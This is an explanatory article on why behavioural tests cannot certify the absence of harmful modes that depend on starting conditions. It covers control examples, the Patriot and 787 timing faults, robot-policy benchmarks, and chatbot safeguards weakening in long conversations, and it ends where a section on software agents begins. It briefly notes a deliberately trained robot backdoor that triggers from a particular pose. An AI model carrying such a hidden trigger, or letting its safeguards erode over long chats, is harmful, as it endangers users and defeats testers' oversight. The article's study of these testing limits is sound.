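# Why behavioural tests cannot certify the absence of a harmful mode that depends on the initial state

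## What is a harmful mode that depends on the initial state?

A harmful mode that depends on the initial state is a pattern of behaviour in an automated system that ends in a specified harm and occurs only when the system starts from certain conditions. The same program behaves well from every other starting condition. The problem arises in testing control systems, robots and software agents. Engineers often judge these systems by observing many runs, which cover only the starting conditions that somebody tried.

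Most of the vocabulary comes from control theory and reinforcement learning, and one everyday case is enough to introduce it. When one car is following another and the car in front brakes, the car behind has to brake too.

### The loop, the trial and the start

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions based on observations. In the following car, the policy is the program that reads the gap and the speeds from the sensors and sets the brake pressure. Braking changes the gap, and the program uses the new gap measurement to set the next brake pressure. A policy runs in a *closed loop* when its actions change the situation it observes next.

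A *fixed policy* chooses actions by a rule that stays the same during testing and use. It can have a memory whose contents change as it runs. The rule can be deterministic, so that the same observations and memory contents always lead to the same action, or it can choose actions partly at random.

A *trial* is one run of the policy in the closed loop, from one initial state to a set time limit. Many papers call it a rollout or an episode. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) simulates the two cars for 10 seconds and counts a failure if the distance between them reaches zero at any moment. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) instead counts a failure if the policy has not completed its task when time runs out. A robot arm that drops a part has failed in this sense without harming anyone.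 The same probability theory applies to both kinds of failure, so results on task failure are still relevant to harm.

The *initial state* is everything that is set when a trial begins and can affect its course. For the two cars, it is, to a first approximation, the gap between them and their speeds. It can also include facts that stay constant throughout the trial. Dietrich and colleagues, for example, treat a system's uncertain parameters as extra state variables that never change, which makes them part of the initial state. In the driving simulator used in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), the initial condition is the shape of the race track.

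### What testers reset without noticing

A tester records the gap and the speeds but can easily overlook the rest of the initial state. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, describes a track test of nearly the same case. Both cars travel at 50 km/h or both at 80 km/h, the gap is between 12 and 40 metres, and the leader brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g. The standard also sets less obvious conditions. The brakes must be between 65 and 100 °C, and the car must have driven at 10 km/h or more for at least a minute and stayed switched on until the test. Until three seconds before the leader brakes, the tester may drive the car at any speed, on any surface, for any length of time. The test can therefore start with a car that has been running for four minutes or for eleven hours, but testers with limited time will mostly choose the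 shorter run.

(The standard binds large manufacturers from September 2029. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the US road-safety regulator proposed in November 2026 to move that date to September 2031, and cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light. Speed and light are both part of the start.)

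In software tests, the part of the initial state that testers overlook can be larger than the part they specify. An agent that works on a computer encounters files, running processes and saved notes left by earlier work, but a test set-up that builds a clean machine for every trial removes them all. A chatbot computes each reply from the whole conversation so far, so a tester who opens a new chat for every question resets that context each time. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can degrade in long ones. The model may correctly point to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI has since worked on the problem, and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes tests built around long conversations,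 in which safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These are OpenAI's own figures, from scenarios it designed, and it gives no rates from before and after. OpenAI also tested across separate conversations, because a warning sign in one chat can change the meaning of a request in the next.

Two hundred earlier messages can be part of the initial state or part of the trial, depending on when the tester says the trial begins. A trial that begins at the first message has to run long enough to reach the long conversation, while one that begins at message 201 requires the tester to set that conversation up beforehand. Tests that use only short, new chats don't cover the long conversation under either definition.

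In robotics, *RoboRecover* (2026) tested six policies on the same simulated tasks, starting either from a normal reset or from a state left by earlier robot motion. On LIBERO, a widely used suite of robot-arm tasks, all six succeeded in at least 85.17% of trials after a reset, but none succeeded in more than 64.40% from the left-over states. The drop shows that a good score after a reset is weak evidence of how a policy will perform from other states. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary use goes wrong, because the benchmark concentrates on states from which a robot has to recover.

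Even a careful tester's list of what makes up the initial state can be incomplete. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) relays a case from Kress-Gazit and colleagues in which a robot policy fell from 13 successes in 20 trials to 0 in 8 after an unrelated change to the lab, on starts the testers took to be identical. Presumably the initial state included something in the lab that nobody had written down.

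### The hazard set and its two probabilities

The *hazard set* is the set of initial states from which the harmful mode occurs. For the two cars, it contains combinations of a short gap and a fast follower. Dietrich and colleagues mapped a hazard set by starting with a region of initial states that a simple model marked as safe, on the optimistic assumption that the car can brake at 8 m/s². They then ran the simulation with braking at 3 m/s². The initial states that led to a collision filled a small area near the edge of the region. Of 100 million initial states drawn uniformly from the whole region, about one in 118 (a share of 0.00845) led to a collision.

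That number depends on the uniform draw as well as on the car. The *test distribution* is the set of probabilities with which the tester draws initial states, and the *deployment distribution* is the set of probabilities with which they occur in use. The *hazard probability* is the chance that one draw lands in the hazard set, written ε under the test distribution and δ under the deployment distribution. For the same car and hazard set, δ would be well above the ε of a uniform draw if drivers habitually tailgate, and lower if they are cautious.

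For each LIBERO task, the trials in *WorldFailBench* (2026) restore 50 saved initial states, with no further variation in the objects' positions or appearance. Every other initial state has probability zero in the test, so if none of the 50 lies in the hazard set, ε is exactly zero, whatever the value of δ. The US braking standard has a similar gap, since its tests with a lead car take place only in daylight.

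### Starts that always fail and starts that sometimes fail

If both the policy and its environment are deterministic, the initial state determines everything that follows. So each initial state either always leads to the harm or never does, and repeating a trial from exactly the same initial state gives no new information.

With randomness in either of them, each start s has its own failure probability, p(s). Uesato and colleagues set this up formally. The tester chooses the initial condition; a second variable, Z, collects all the randomness in the agent and the environment, and the tester can neither observe nor control it. The failure probability of a start is the chance, over Z, that a trial from it ends in catastrophe. The overall failure rate is the average of these chances, with each start weighted by its probability P(s) of coming up:

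failure rate = Σ P(s) · p(s), summed over all starts s

(For a continuous quantity such as the gap, an integral replaces the sum.) In the deterministic case, every p(s) is 0 or 1, and the failure rate equals the hazard probability. In the random case, the hazard set must include every start with p(s) above zero, so that an empty set means the harm cannot happen. The failure rate is then the hazard probability times the average p(s) inside the hazard set. If one start in a thousand is hazardous, and hazardous starts fail half the time, one trial in two thousand fails.

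Policies with the same average failure rate can fail in very different ways. Suppose one braking program fails at random in one trial out of a thousand, whatever the initial state. A second fails every time from one initial state in a thousand and never from the rest. Their average failure rates are equal, but only the second program has a harmful mode that depends on the initial state. If each program is run a thousand times from a single ordinary initial state, the first has about a 63% chance of failing at least once, while the second will not fail even in a million runs.

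Real policies tend to fall between these extremes. Ankile and colleagues tested one on a simulated robot arm that has to fit a nut over a peg. They fixed 80 starting positions of the nut and ran the same policy 50 times from each. It succeeded in 85.95% of the 4,000 trials, and the 20 hardest starts produced 94.8% of the failures. The policy therefore failed in about 53% of the trials from those 20 starts and about 1% of the trials from the other 60, so the overall success rate doesn't describe either group. Fifty runs without a failure don't prove that a start is harmless either, because a start with a p(s) of 2% has a 36% chance of passing all fifty.

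### Hardware faults and policies that change

A random hardware fault differs from a harmful mode because something has broken. The US braking standard treats the two separately. It requires the car to detect its own malfunctions and turn on a warning light, and testers run the performance tests only when the light is off. In a harmful mode the light stays off, because the sensors and brakes work and the program does what its rule prescribes for that initial state. Replacing parts does not help, and neither does adding a second computer that runs the same program on the same inputs.

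A sensor that is already dead when the trial begins is part of the initial state, but a sensor failure at a random moment during the trial is part of the trial's randomness. Such a failure increases p(s) for any initial state s from which the policy needs that sensor.

The policy that causes harm in a harmful mode is the same one that passed the tests. Likewise, a chatbot follows the same rule as a conversation grows longer, although its context changes. Retraining or updating a policy after testing is a separate problem, because the old trials then describe a policy that is no longer in use. For this reason, Ankile and colleagues hold their policy's parameters constant within each round of data collection, so that all the outcomes in a round describe the same policy.

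### Three claims that people confuse

In a *black-box test*, testers set a policy's inputs and observe its behaviour without inspecting its internals. A *clean campaign* is a series of trials in which the testers observed no harm. After a clean campaign of black-box tests, people make claims that differ greatly in strength but are often worded similarly.

The weakest is that the testers saw no failure. This is a report about the past, and about the starts they happened to draw.

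A stronger claim is that the failure probability lies below a stated number. That number is an *upper confidence bound*, calculated so that it falls below the true probability in at most a stated share of test campaigns, say one in twenty. Calculating it takes only the number of trials and a little algebra. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, the safety assurance company DNV urges engineers to make this kind of claim instead of just reporting that a sample contained no failures. DNV adds that for the claim to hold, the simulator or test rig must resemble the real system closely enough, the assumed operating distribution must be appropriate, and the statistical requirements must be met.

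The strongest claim is that no initial state in a stated range belongs to the hazard set. To *certify absence* is to establish this claim. The certificate applies only to the stated range, so a certificate for gaps of 12 to 40 metres does not cover a gap of 8 metres.

An empty hazard set implies a failure probability of zero under any distribution over that range, but a low failure probability does not imply an empty hazard set. A policy that fails once in a million trials satisfies the claim "below one in a hundred thousand", and its hazard set is not empty. How much this matters depends on the scale of use. OpenAI says people have hundreds of millions of safe interactions with ChatGPT a day; at one failure per million, a hundred million trials would produce about a hundred harms. Even a failure probability of exactly zero does not imply an empty hazard set. If the tester draws the gap from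 a continuous range, any single exact gap has probability zero, and the hazard set could consist of just that gap. That case is mainly of theoretical interest, but the 50 saved starts are a practical concern, because there ε can be zero while δ is large.

In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) sort black-box testing methods by three goals: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability. Proving that there are no failures is not among them. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) assign proofs of safety properties to white-box methods, which use information about the system's internals.

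## How can a policy fail from a few starting states and behave well from all the others?

Even a control problem that fits on one line can have a harmful mode that depends on the initial state, and you can check its numbers with a pocket calculator.

### An unstable system with a limited motor

Let x be the distance of a device from the point where it should rest, such as the lean of a broomstick that somebody balances on a palm. Without control, x grows at a rate equal to itself. At 0.2 the device drifts away at 0.2 per second, and at 0.4 it drifts twice as fast. A motor pushes back with a force u, and the policy sets that force:

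x' = x + u, where u = −3x but never goes below −1 or above 1

Here x' is the change in x per second, and the limit on u is the greatest force the motor can exert. Harm occurs when the device reaches a distance of 2 from its resting point in either direction.

Within 1/3 of zero, the motor stays below its limit and the two terms add up to −2x, so the device's distance from zero shrinks by a factor of about 7.4 every second. Between 1/3 and 1, the motor pushes with its full force of 1 against a weaker drift, so the device still returns, though very slowly if it starts close to 1. Beyond 1, the drift is stronger than the motor and increases with distance, so the device moves away from zero faster and faster. At exactly 1, the two forces cancel, and the device stays there until something disturbs it. The hazard set is therefore every start with |x| above 1.

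Better tuning, such as u = −30x, would make the motor reach its limit sooner but leave the hazard set the same, because no rule can make the motor push harder than 1. Closed loops with unstable components are only locally stable, meaning they return to rest only from starts that are near enough. The control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) lists this among the basic facts of the field.

Suppose testers draw x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25. The edge of the hazard set is then four standard deviations out, and the hazard probability ε is about 6.3 in 100,000. The chance that 1,000 independent draws all miss the hazard set is (1 − 0.0000633)^1000, or about 0.94. So the usual result of 1,000 trials is a clean campaign, although the policy fails from every start beyond 1. (If starts in use are more spread out than in the tests, δ is larger than ε.)

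### Trials that stop too soon

Even a draw from inside the hazard set doesn't guarantee that the testers see the harm. Compare a start at 0.99 with one at 1.01. As long as the motor is pushing at full force, the position after t seconds is

x(t) = 1 + (x(0) − 1)·e^t

so the first device is at 1 − 0.01e^t and the second at 1 + 0.01e^t. The distance between them is 0.02e^t, which is only 0.05 after one second and 0.15 after two. After four seconds the devices are at 0.45 and 1.55. The first is on its way back to zero, while the second passes 2 after about 4.6 seconds. A 4-second trial from 1.01 therefore ends without harm, and a tester who records only pass or fail will log it as clean. A tester who plots the whole run would see x at 1.55 and climbing.

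In general, a trial of T seconds ends in harm only from starts at least e^−T beyond the edge. For the same test distribution, this gives:

| Length of each trial | Harm appears only from starts beyond | Expected harms in 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.368 | 0.0045 |
| 2 seconds | 1.135 | 0.56 |
| 4 seconds | 1.018 | 4.6 |
| 8 seconds | 1.0003 | 6.3 |

Trials of 4 seconds miss more than a quarter of the hazard probability, and trials of 1 second miss almost all of it. Eight seconds is long enough here only because the drift is fast. A device that drifted ten times more slowly would need trials ten times as long, and testers who don't know the rate of drift can't tell which row of the table applies to their trials.

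### Basins of attraction

In the theory of dynamical systems, an *attractor* is a state, or a pattern of motion, that a system settles into. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states that lead there. In the example, zero is an attractor, its basin runs from −1 to 1, and the basin's boundary consists of the two end points.

*How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the idea with a marble on a hilly track, immersed in honey so that it has no momentum. The marble rolls back if it is pushed a little way up the side of its valley, but not if it is pushed over the hilltop. The curvature at the bottom of the valley determines how fast the marble returns from a small push, but it contains no information about where the hilltops are.

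Engineers often check stability by linearisation, which approximates the system as a straight line near its resting point. This check measures only the curvature at the bottom. Suppose we replace the motor in the example with a weaker one whose limit is 0.5. Near zero the device still follows −2x, and the two motors produce identical runs from any start within 1/6 of zero. But the weaker motor's basin ends at 0.5, and its hazard probability under the same test distribution is 4.6%, over 700 times higher than the original motor's.

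The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. Menck and colleagues simulated networks of 100 coupled oscillators that have to keep in step. As the wiring became more random, the standard linear measure improved while the basin of the synchronised state shrank.

### Boundaries with no clear edge

A boundary made of two points is very simple. If a tester can place the device to within 0.01, the outcome is uncertain only for starts between 0.99 and 1.01, and placing it ten times more accurately makes that range ten times narrower.

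Sommerer's *The End of Classical Determinism* shows how this breaks down, using a particle that moves with friction across a landscape with two valleys. Among pairs of starting points a small distance d apart, the share that end up in different valleys shrinks in proportion to d^α, where α is called the uncertainty exponent. For a particle moving freely along a line, α is 1, as in the motor example. When a periodic force shakes the particle, the boundary between starting points that lead to different valleys becomes *fractal*, with more detail at every magnification, and α drops to 0.85. Placing the particle ten times more accurately then reduces the uncertainty about where it will end up only sevenfold. In the last version, the particle can also move sideways in a landscape that is symmetrical about its centre line, and α is about 0.01. Sommerer calculates that placing this particle ten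 billion times more accurately would reduce the uncertainty by only 25%.

The basins in this last version are *riddled*. Every region around a start that leads to one valley, however small, contains a positive share of starts that lead to the other. A clean trial therefore doesn't guarantee a clean result from any neighbouring start, or even from a repeat of the same trial, since nobody can reproduce a physical start exactly.

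Fractal boundaries are probably a more realistic concern than riddled basins for most machines. McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) expected fractal boundaries to be common in typical systems. Riddled basins need a special structure, usually a symmetry that keeps some motions on a fixed surface. *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) concludes that riddled basins do not usually appear in practice, because most ordinary systems lack such a surface. Sommerer argues, however, that symmetry is common in engineering, and cites a laboratory circuit of coupled oscillators in which experimenters found riddled basins. Riddled basins are therefore most likely to occur in systems built from identical coupled parts.

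Where riddling occurs, it can produce very rare failures. Lai, Grebogi and colleagues (1996) studied how riddling begins and found that an extremely small fraction of trajectories diverge when the symmetry is slightly imperfect.

Fine boundaries affect predictions for single starts much more than failure rates. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, simulated a driven pendulum with fractal boundaries from 50 fixed starts at several levels of numerical precision. Some starts led to a different final motion when the precision changed, but the share of 1,000 random starts that reached each motion mostly stayed within one standard error. So for a policy with fractal boundaries, random trials can still estimate how often it fails, even if nobody can predict whether a given start near the boundary will fail. In a second system, however, where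 each basin is riddled with points from the others, the shares themselves varied by up to 50%.

### Attractors that starts near rest do not reach

A standard way for engineers to look for unwanted behaviour is to calculate where the system can rest, start it very close to each of these points, and watch where it goes. This works in the motor example, where setting x' to zero gives resting points at −1, 0 and 1, and a run from 1.001 reaches the harm in about 7 seconds.

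Kuznetsov (2015), in *Hidden attractors in fundamental problems and engineering models*, defines a *hidden attractor* as one whose basin does not touch the immediate surroundings of any resting point, so this search fails to find it. A system whose only resting point is stable may still settle into a permanent oscillation from certain distant starts. According to Kuznetsov, there is no standard way to predict whether a system has a hidden attractor. *Reconstructing hidden attractors with reservoir computing* (2026) lists reported cases in mechanical oscillators, electronic circuits and power systems, and notes that finding them takes specialised searches and carefully chosen starts.

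A plausible rule for proving stability also failed because of hidden attractors. In 1957 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman proposed a check for loops with one nonlinear part: replace that part with a straight line, and try every slope that the nonlinear part has anywhere. If the loop was stable for every such slope, he thought it intuitively clear that the real system would always return to its single resting point. Mathematicians have since found counterexamples, in which the loop passes the check for every slope and still oscillates forever from some starts. Unlike these counterexamples, the motor example would fail Kalman's check, because the slope of u is zero once the motor is at its limit, and with zero slope x grows.

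Simulation can hide these attractors too. Kuznetsov describes a phase-locked loop, a circuit that keeps a local oscillator in step with a reference signal. The loop locks when simulated with MATLAB Simulink's default settings, but never locks from the same starting state with a finer error tolerance. It has a stable oscillation and an unstable one very close together, and if the simulator's time step is larger than the gap between them, the computed path can jump across both. A simulated trial can therefore show no failure even when it starts in the hazard set.

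### Learned policies and compounding error

Engineers don't write a rule like u = −3x by hand for most modern robots. In *imitation learning*, they record an expert doing the task and fit a policy to the recordings. The policy copies the expert well in situations the expert encountered. A small mistake takes the robot slightly off the expert's path, where there are fewer recordings, so its next mistake tends to be larger. This is called *compounding error*.

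A starting state that the training data covers poorly puts the policy in this position from the first moment. Suppose an engineer trains a copy of the motor rule on recordings that all start within 0.5 of zero, and the copy outputs zero everywhere else. The copy matches every recording, but its hazard set begins at 0.5 instead of 1. Comparing the copy with the recordings can't reveal this, because no recording goes farther than 0.5 from zero.

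How fast the errors grow depends on the task. For discrete choices, such as chess moves, classical theory limits the growth to a polynomial in the length of the trial. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that with continuous actions the error in use can be exponentially larger than the error on the expert's own data, even when the expert is smooth and the system is stable without control. In their proof, the recordings fit two possible systems, and the learner can't tell which one it faces. Imitating the expert closely enough to do well on the recordings destabilises one of the two.

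That proof covers smooth policies that are deterministic or add the same random noise everywhere. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, policies that commit to several actions at a time did better. But if the system may be unstable, as in the motor example, there are tasks on which no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain imitation works with little compounding if the expert keeps the system stable and the recordings are spread widely enough. All these theorems concern error averaged over the expert's distribution of starts. They explain why coverage matters but don't identify the starts from which a particular policy will fail.

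The same mistakes can also cause more failures in one machine than in another. Many robot policies output a target position, and a simpler controller turns it into motor force. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, derives an upper limit on the failure probability that depends on the policy's prediction error multiplied by how much the closed loop amplifies it. In the simplest case, for mistakes of a given size, doubling the controller's stiffness doubles the variance of the robot's position error, and doubling the damping halves it. A set-up with a smaller prediction error on held-out recordings can therefore have a higher limit on its failure probability. Seo's analysis assumes that every trial starts exactly on the expert's path and that the error follows a stable linear model. In such a model, the robot returns towards the path from every starting state, so there is no basin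 boundary. The result therefore covers drift during a trial but not a bad start.

### Measuring a basin with random starts

Because basins are hard to map when the state has many variables, Menck and colleagues proposed measuring only their volume. They draw starting states uniformly from a chosen region, simulate each one until its outcome is clear, and calculate the share that returns to the desired state. This estimates the *basin stability*, S, which is the true share for the whole region. Schultz and colleagues allow any probability distribution instead of a uniform one. If the harm is failing to return, S is one minus the hazard probability. For the motor under the test distribution, S is about 0.99994.

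With N starts, the standard error of the estimate is

√(S(1 − S)/N)

regardless of how many variables the system has. Menck and colleagues used 500 starts for networks with 300 variables, which kept the error below 0.023. That is precise enough to compare two networks whose basin stabilities differ clearly, but it is hundreds of times larger than the motor's hazard probability. With 500 draws from the test distribution, the motor returns every time with probability 97%. The estimate is then exactly 1, and putting 1 into the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the hazard set is still there. It would take about 16,000 starts to expect even one failure.

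Basin stability also depends on the region from which the starting states are drawn. For the motor, uniform starts between −1 and 1 give a basin stability of 1, while starts between −2 and 2 give 0.5, and both numbers are correct. Menck and colleagues tried other regions and saw no qualitative difference, but that supports only the comparison between networks. Holding part of the initial state fixed causes a similar problem. *Multistability in the Duffing--Holmes oscillator* (2026) points out that a map of the basins with one of three coordinates fixed is exact for that slice but may not represent the whole space.

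The volume of a basin also doesn't determine its shape. A basin stability of 0.5 could mean one wide safe interval, as it does for the motor, or safe and unsafe strips that alternate every hundredth of a unit. A small disturbance to the starting state is far more dangerous in the second case.

Finally, a system can do harm before it settles. Basin stability counts a robot arm that hits someone and then returns to its normal position as a success. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems*, by van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues, develops a version of the measure that accounts for what happens before the system settles, including how long it takes to return. The procedure in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) also records each start's convergence time and distance from the attractors, along with its final outcome.

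## Where has this kind of failure been observed?

The recorded cases involve a missile battery, an airliner, simulated robot arms and software agents. In each case, one part of the initial state largely determines the outcome, and ordinary tests barely vary that part.

### Time since the last restart

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to the clock in the battery's computer.

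The clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the computer started. To predict where a missile would appear next, the program converted the count into seconds, and this conversion lost a little precision because the computer's registers held only 24 binary digits. The loss works out at about 95 billionths of a second for every tenth of a second counted. The radar then looked for the missile only inside a small predicted area, called the range gate, and filtered out everything else. As the clock error grew, the gate moved away from the missile:

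| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

According to the officials responsible for the Patriot, the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%. Data from Israeli batteries showed a 20% shift after 8 hours, so the shift would reach 50% after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. If a trial is one attempt to track a Scud, the clock reading is part of the initial state, and the hazard set contains every initial state with a clock reading above about 20 hours.

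The Patriot's designers expected a mobile battery to operate for only a few hours in one place, against aircraft flying at up to Mach 2. A test based on those expectations would miss the fault. A restart takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets the clock to zero, so a test that starts with one and lasts an afternoon never gets near 20 hours. The shift is also proportional to the target's speed, so the same clock error moves the gate two and a half times as far for a Scud, which flies at about Mach 5, as for a Mach 2 aircraft. During the war, the army put its batteries in permanent positions and left some running for days.

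The army received the Israeli data two weeks before the attack. Its officials thought the Israeli way of using the system was unusual, and they did not work out how long a battery could run before it became useless. They corrected the software and warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. The project office later ran an endurance test.

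US commanders had decided not to attach data recorders to their batteries because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. With no recording of the failed engagement, GAO checked the army's explanation against the program's code and repeated the key calculations. The fault is arithmetical, so these checks are strong evidence.

Boeing found a similar fault in its 787 airliner. A safety directive in the Federal Register (2015), the US government's official journal, explains that each of the four main generators has a control unit with a software counter. After 248 days of continuous power the counter overflows, and the unit goes into a failsafe mode. If all four units were switched on at the same time, they all do this at the same time, and the aircraft loses all its alternating-current power in whatever phase of flight it happens to be. The pilots could then lose control. (The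 directive doesn't give the counter's size, but a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second overflows after 248.6 days, so that is probably the design.)

The relevant part of the initial state is the count in each of the four units. If the crew had switched the units on an hour apart, the units would fail an hour apart. If all the counts agree, the units fail together, so spare generators give no protection.

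Boeing discovered the problem in laboratory testing, so tests can reach such a state. A test doesn't have to run for 248 days, because testers can start it with the counter already close to its limit. But to do that, they have to know that the counter exists and that it matters.

As a temporary fix, the directive required airlines to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days. In 2018 the US aviation regulator replaced this with a requirement to install new software. Restarting the Patriot every few hours would also have prevented any significant shift. So restarting hides this kind of fault from testers, but it also keeps the system out of the hazard set if users restart as often as testers do.

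### Robot arms that expect objects in their usual places

Many recent robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Developers commonly compare them on the LIBERO benchmark. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except that the objects' starting positions differ by amounts too small to see. A policy can therefore score well by repeating the movements it learned in training.

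To check whether policies do this, Zhou and colleagues changed the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and ran 50 trials per task. They tested three well-known policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which succeed in over 90% of standard trials. With the objects in new positions, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero on the LIBERO-Goal tasks, and π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials. The failures looked like memorised movement. When the experimenters moved an object, the arm reached for where the object had been in training, and when they removed the object, the arm still closed its gripper there.

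The changes in position were larger than some descriptions suggest. Zhou and colleagues write that even small offsets cause failure, and report that the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 drop to zero beyond a shift of 0.2 "units", which they do not define, and that of π0.5 beyond about 0.4. *RageVLA* (2026) examines the released code and finds shifts of 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35 centimetres, in files labelled 0.1 to 0.5. If the labels match the units, the first two policies fail beyond 14 centimetres and π0.5 beyond about 28. In the main position test, two to four objects exchange places. The results are good evidence that these policies depend on a familiar layout, but they don't show that a shift of a centimetre or two would make them fail.

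Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, also changed the starting pose of the robot itself. They altered the arm's initial joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians, which would be about 6 to 29 degrees. In a separate test they added objects to the scene or moved the target object. These are the success rates for four of the ten policies they tested:

| Policy | Standard start | Changed arm pose | Changed object layout |
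|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 37.2% | 77.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 6.6% | 70.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 50.3% | 34.3% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.1% | 31.6% |

UniVLA scored 50.3% when the arm started in a changed pose, the best result of any policy, but its score for changed layouts was among the lowest. A policy that copes with changes to one part of the initial state can therefore still be weak on another. Policies can also do worse when several parts change together. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each pair of changes they studied, and success fell further than it would have if the two changes had acted independently. Tests that vary only one part of the initial state at a time can therefore overstate a policy's reliability.

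Training on more varied recordings helped less with changed arm poses than with moved cameras. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful runs from altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the arm started in a different pose.

Newer policies have closed much of this gap. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes one that succeeds in 96.2% of LIBERO-Plus trials with a changed arm pose, against 98.2% from the standard start. Its average over all seven kinds of change is 87.8%, and moved cameras and large rearrangements of the scene still cause failures. The 2025 scores are therefore no longer typical of the best policies, but they show that a policy with a standard score of 94% could fail more than nine trials in ten from another arm pose.

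*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies in 93,800 runs. The policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of normal trials, but in only 40% to 63% of trials with one of 22 disturbances. Most of these disturbances, such as camera noise and delayed commands, act during the run, so the overall drop doesn't measure the effect of the initial state. The wording of the instruction, however, is fixed at the start. When Chen and colleagues added competing content to it, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% of its normal success rate, while most of the other policies kept over 60%. OpenVLA-OFT kept about 65% under other changes of wording.

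Benchmarks of this kind test only changes that somebody thought of. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) instead starts trials from states left by robots' actual failures, such as an object knocked out of place. A benchmark with thousands of starts also usually gives little information about any one of them. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), each pass through LIBERO-Plus tries each of 10,030 configurations once, so three passes give three trials per configuration. That is enough to compare average scores but not to tell a start that always fails from one that fails half the time.

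A test script can also change the initial state without anyone intending it. In the training recordings for LIBERO-10, a group of longer tasks, the robot usually begins with its gripper open. The official test script has the robot wait while the objects appear but doesn't open the gripper, so trials start with it more closed. Some other scripts open it first. *Diffusion ReRoll* (2026) finds that this difference greatly affects how hard the tasks are, and warns that published comparisons may mix scores from both procedures. Two teams could then report different success rates for the same policy while believing they ran the same test.

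In all these cases, the dependence on the initial state is a side effect of training. Researchers have also deliberately used training to plant a harmful mode that appears only when a robot starts in a particular pose.

### Turning a success into a failure

*WorldFailBench* searches for scenes where a small change turns a robot policy's success into failure. It tests *world models*, neural networks that predict what a robot's cameras will see next and can stand in for a conventional simulator. Checking whether a world model reproduces a policy's failures requires first finding where those failures begin in the conventional simulator.

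The procedure changes the position, angle or size of one object in steps, and keeps the policy, the task and the rest of the scene fixed. The policy runs ten times at each step. If the success rates at two neighbouring steps differ by at least 30 percentage points, the pair becomes a candidate for the benchmark. The benchmark has 60 pairs from LIBERO and 60 from RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots.

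In a RoboTwin task that involves adjusting a bottle, the policy LingBot-VLA-v2 succeeded every time the bottle started at −60 degrees and failed every time it started at −80 degrees. A tester who tried starting angles only as far as −60 degrees would have seen no sign of the failure at −80.

With only ten runs per step, a policy whose true success rate is 50% at two neighbouring steps would still show measured rates at least 30 points apart about 26% of the time. Choosing pairs for their large differences could therefore fill the benchmark with pairs that differ only by chance. To guard against this, the researchers fixed the list of pairs and then measured the success rates again with new random seeds. On RoboTwin, the same step had the lower success rate in repeat runs for at least 95% of the pairs, and the size of the difference changed by only 0.5 to 2 points on average. The boundaries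 there are therefore real, but because the procedure selects large drops, it doesn't show what share of all scenes lies near such a boundary.

The world models reproduced these boundaries poorly. For the bottle, four of the seven predicted that success would rise at −80 degrees, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 points. The real fall was 100 points. Across all 60 RoboTwin pairs, 95.2% of the world models' predictions understated the size of the change. Testers who replace a conventional simulator with one of these models could therefore start a trial inside the hazard set and still record a success.

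### Software agents in a world with other people

Most benchmarks for software agents supply only the messages and records that the task needs. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) measured the effect of adding other material.

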